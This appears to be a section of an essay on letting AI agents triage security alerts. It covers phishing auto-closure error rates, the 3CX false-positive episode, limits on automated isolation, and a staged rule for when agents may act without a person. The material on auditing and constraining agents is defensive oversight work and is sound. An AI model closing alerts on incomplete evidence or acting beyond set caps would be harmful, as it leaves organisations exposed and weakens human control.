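Microsoft's phishing agent already closes emails it classifies as harmless, without human review. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol and makes the best case for it. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict mostly agreed with it, so having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. With an error-free agent, the protocol raised the share of attacks caught from 79% to 88%.

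The case is weaker for an agent that makes mistakes. Bono reports that 80% precision and recall is close to what Microsoft measured on large random samples, so the agent misses about one malicious email in five. At that level, 70% of attacks were caught under the protocol, compared with 79% by analysts working without AI. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates the difference at 4 percentage points, which he finds is not statistically significant. He concludes that the protocol does not reduce protection, but the uncertainty ranges from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better, and the estimate falls outside the 3-point band he gave as an example of an acceptable change.

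Human review would catch some of the attacks the agent misses, since analysts who saw its wrong "not malicious" verdicts still overruled 54% of them. At Microsoft's rates, about 119 of every 1,000 reported emails are malicious, and the agent closes 24 of those along with 857 harmless ones. Reviewing all 881 closures would take about 26 hours at the 1.8 minutes that analysts spent on a harmless email. It would catch 13 more attacks and raise about 120 false alarms. Spending two hours to catch each attack seems worthwhile if one successful phishing email can lead to a stolen account, but not if other defenses usually stop the thief.

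The second objection is that the SOC stops learning. If analysts see only escalated alerts, they find out how many of those were false, but not how many real attacks the agent closed as harmless. Nobody would notice a gradual decline in the agent's accuracy, or the wrong labels that its closures add to the training data.

Neither objection requires people to read everything. For reported phishing, 24 of 881 closures were attacks, so a random review of about 110 closures has a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes three or four hours, so Bono's protocol plus a regular audit is a reasonable policy there. The auditors shouldn't see the agent's verdict, because analysts without it caught 83% of the same attacks. For alerts where only one closure in 180,000 is an attack, an audit would need too many reviews to be practical, so closing those alerts unread has to be justified by tests with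 planted attacks.

### 3CX: a clean result from the wrong check

In March 2023, 3CX mistook genuine alerts for false alarms after a check that could not have shown whether they were real. The company makes software for phone calls over the internet and has more than 600,000 customers, according to MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025). One of its employees had installed a tampered copy of a discontinued trading program, which attackers used to reach the systems that build 3CX's desktop app and insert malware into the app.

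SentinelOne (2023), a security company, saw a spike in detections of the app from 22 March. Its software blocked and quarantined the installers based on what the program did, although the files carried a valid signature.

In CyberScoop's *'They outsmarted us'*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company hadn't taken the warning very seriously because security products flagged such apps quite often. Staff uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus programs, and none of them flagged it, "so we just left it at that", he said. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reproduces his remarks to The Register that they checked again a few days later and got the same result. The company changed its mind after the security firm CrowdStrike published its findings on 29 March, a week after the first spike.

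VirusTotal's result was accurate but gave almost no evidence that the file was safe. Antivirus programs often miss new malware in a properly signed file. If 90% of such malware and 99% of harmless apps pass the scan, a clean result lowers a 2% probability of attack only to 1.8%. Scanning the same file again days later adds little unless the antivirus companies have learned something new since the first scan.

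Waiting for the app to do something suspicious wouldn't have helped much either. MITRE records that the malware could pick a random date one to four weeks ahead and stay inactive until then. Elastic, another security company, warned customers that alerts might not appear for about seven days and told them not to create exceptions, which are rules that suppress future alerts.

An AI agent could easily repeat 3CX's reasoning. It would find a known vendor, a valid signature, a history of false alarms and a clean scan, and could cite all four correctly in its rationale. *Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the case to argue that agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. One practical way to apply this is to ask how often each item the agent cites would also be present in a real attack. A tampered update from the vendor's own systems, for example, would nearly always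 have a valid signature.

### Acting before anyone has checked

Despite the 3CX case, software should not always block first, because its alarms can be false. In May 2026 N-able's *Advisory* (2026) warned that an upgraded version of SentinelOne's program was flagging parts of its own older version as ransomware, which could trigger automated responses depending on a customer's settings. In a forum thread titled *SentinelOne (S1) just destroyed Atera*, a user reports that a similar false alarm about remote management software cut more than 400 machines off the network. This is a single unverified post, but such an error is plausible because the same file is on every machine, so the software makes the same mistake everywhere at once.

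For actions like this, the SOC has to choose between acting first and checking first. Since someone will check the alert either way, the cost of the check cancels out. What remains is *W*, the harm a wrong action does before staff reverse it, and *D*, the damage an attacker does during the check. Acting first is cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

The earlier threshold applies here with different costs, which show why reversibility matters. Suppose a check takes half an hour and an attacker would do $5,000 of damage in that time. Wrongly isolating a laptop wastes about $50 of someone's work, so the software should isolate it if the probability that it is compromised is above 1%. Wrongly isolating the payroll server on payday might cost $50,000, which raises the threshold to 91%.

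The formula treats each alert separately, so it fails when 400 laptops go offline at once. A SOC should therefore cap automated actions, for example at five isolations an hour, and require a person's approval beyond that. The cap would slow the response to a real ransomware outbreak, so someone with the authority to lift the cap has to be on call at night.

### A track record or a readable model

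A SOC that relies on audits and planted tests trusts a track record instead of an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London defended this kind of trust for medical AI in 2019. *"Just" accuracy?* summarizes his argument that proven accuracy matters most, because doctors often can't say how a treatment works and opaque decisions are commonplace in medicine. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, and trials later showed the theory was false.

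Rudin takes the opposite view for high-stakes decisions and recommends models that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, and two of her other points apply well to triage. First, people often have information that the model lacks, and they can't tell whether an opaque model's score already includes it. Judges who used COMPAS may not have realized that it ignored the seriousness of the current crime. Similarly, an analyst who hears that a log collector has failed can't tell whether an opaque model's score accounts for the failure. Second, readable models can become more accurate because they help people notice problems in the data. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

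London and Rudin disagree less about SOCs than they seem to, because London's argument requires a measured track record. Clinical trials provide one by following patients until the outcome is known, but a SOC rarely learns the outcome of an alert it closed. Attackers also change their methods to avoid detection, and the vendor may replace the model. London's argument therefore supports automation much more strongly for reported phishing, where audits can measure the track record, than for rare intrusions.

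Rudin's remedy has limits too. Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read a list of rules, and simple models may miss rare attacks. A SOC that insisted on readable models for everything would have to give up agents that investigate alerts, and many alerts would go uninvestigated.

Later replies in the medical literature narrow the dispute further. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when a system helps allocate scarce medical care, fairness requires reasons as well as accuracy. In security, that argument applies to an employee suspended over an insider-threat score, but not to a blocked file. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to critics such as Rudin that even an approximate explanation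 can help people understand a system and can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. In security, the experiments on analysts only weakly support the claim about accuracy.

Both sides mostly discuss the model, but the 02:14 alert went wrong because of its data. A track record measures average performance on alerts whose logs were mostly complete, so it is a poor guide to an alert whose logs are missing. A perfectly readable model would have made the same mistake with the same stale travel record. A SOC has to check the evidence for each alert separately, whichever side it finds more convincing.

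### A rule for granting authority

The checks can run in this order, and ordinary software can do most of them:

1. **Is the evidence complete?** Every search must have run without an error, every source must have entries covering the whole period searched, and every record must be younger than its maximum age. If not, the agent may not close the alert, whatever its confidence.
2. **Has this version proved reliable on this type of alert?** It must have passed planted tests for that type, and audits must not have found a miss that nobody has explained. A new model or prompt has to pass again.
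3. **Is the calibrated probability on the right side of the threshold?** Each action has its own threshold, based on its own costs.
4. **Can staff undo the action quickly?** If not, a person approves it first. If so, the cap still applies.

Applied to some common recommendations, the rule might give these results:

| Recommendation | Harm if wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate an alert | Half an hour of an analyst's time | Software |
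| Close an alert about a scan that the firewall blocked | Usually small | Software, with planted tests and occasional audits |
| Close a reported email as harmless | A colleague may open the same email | Software, with regular blind audits |
| Isolate one laptop | Half an hour of lost work | Software above 1%, up to five an hour |
| Isolate the payroll server | Late wages for the whole company | A manager on call |
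| Close a new-country sign-in with a large download | Stolen data that nobody can get back | An analyst |
| Wipe a machine | Lost files and lost evidence | Two people |

The 02:14 alert fails the first check for two reasons. The remote-access logs ended before the period the agent searched, and the travel record was far older than a sensible age limit for records of a person's whereabouts (perhaps two days). The software would therefore have blocked the closure and sent the alert to the night-shift analyst with both faults at the top of the screen.

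The alert is also worth investigating on cost grounds. The corrected probability for the classifier's 0.90 score is about 0.09%, which is still almost 90 times the 0.001% threshold for a $50 investigation. Even if a stolen account led to a breach of average cost only one time in ten, the alert would justify a half-hour investigation.

Whether to lock the account while the analyst investigates is harder to decide. Suppose a wrong lock costs $20 because the employee can't work for half an hour, and giving an attacker another half-hour of access could cost the company $50,000. The threshold is then 0.04%, and the probability of an attack is 0.09%, so the software should lock the account. But it would lock out about 1,100 employees for every attacker, and frequent lockouts lead people to look for ways around the system. Asking the employee to confirm the sign-in on a registered phone would cost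 less and stop most attackers who have only the password.

If the evidence had been complete, with a travel record from the previous day and remote-access logs that showed nothing unusual, the agent would have passed the first check. But an attacker can steal an account while its owner really is abroad. Before the SOC lets the agent close such alerts alone, it should test the agent on a planted case with a traveling employee, a correct travel record and a stolen password.
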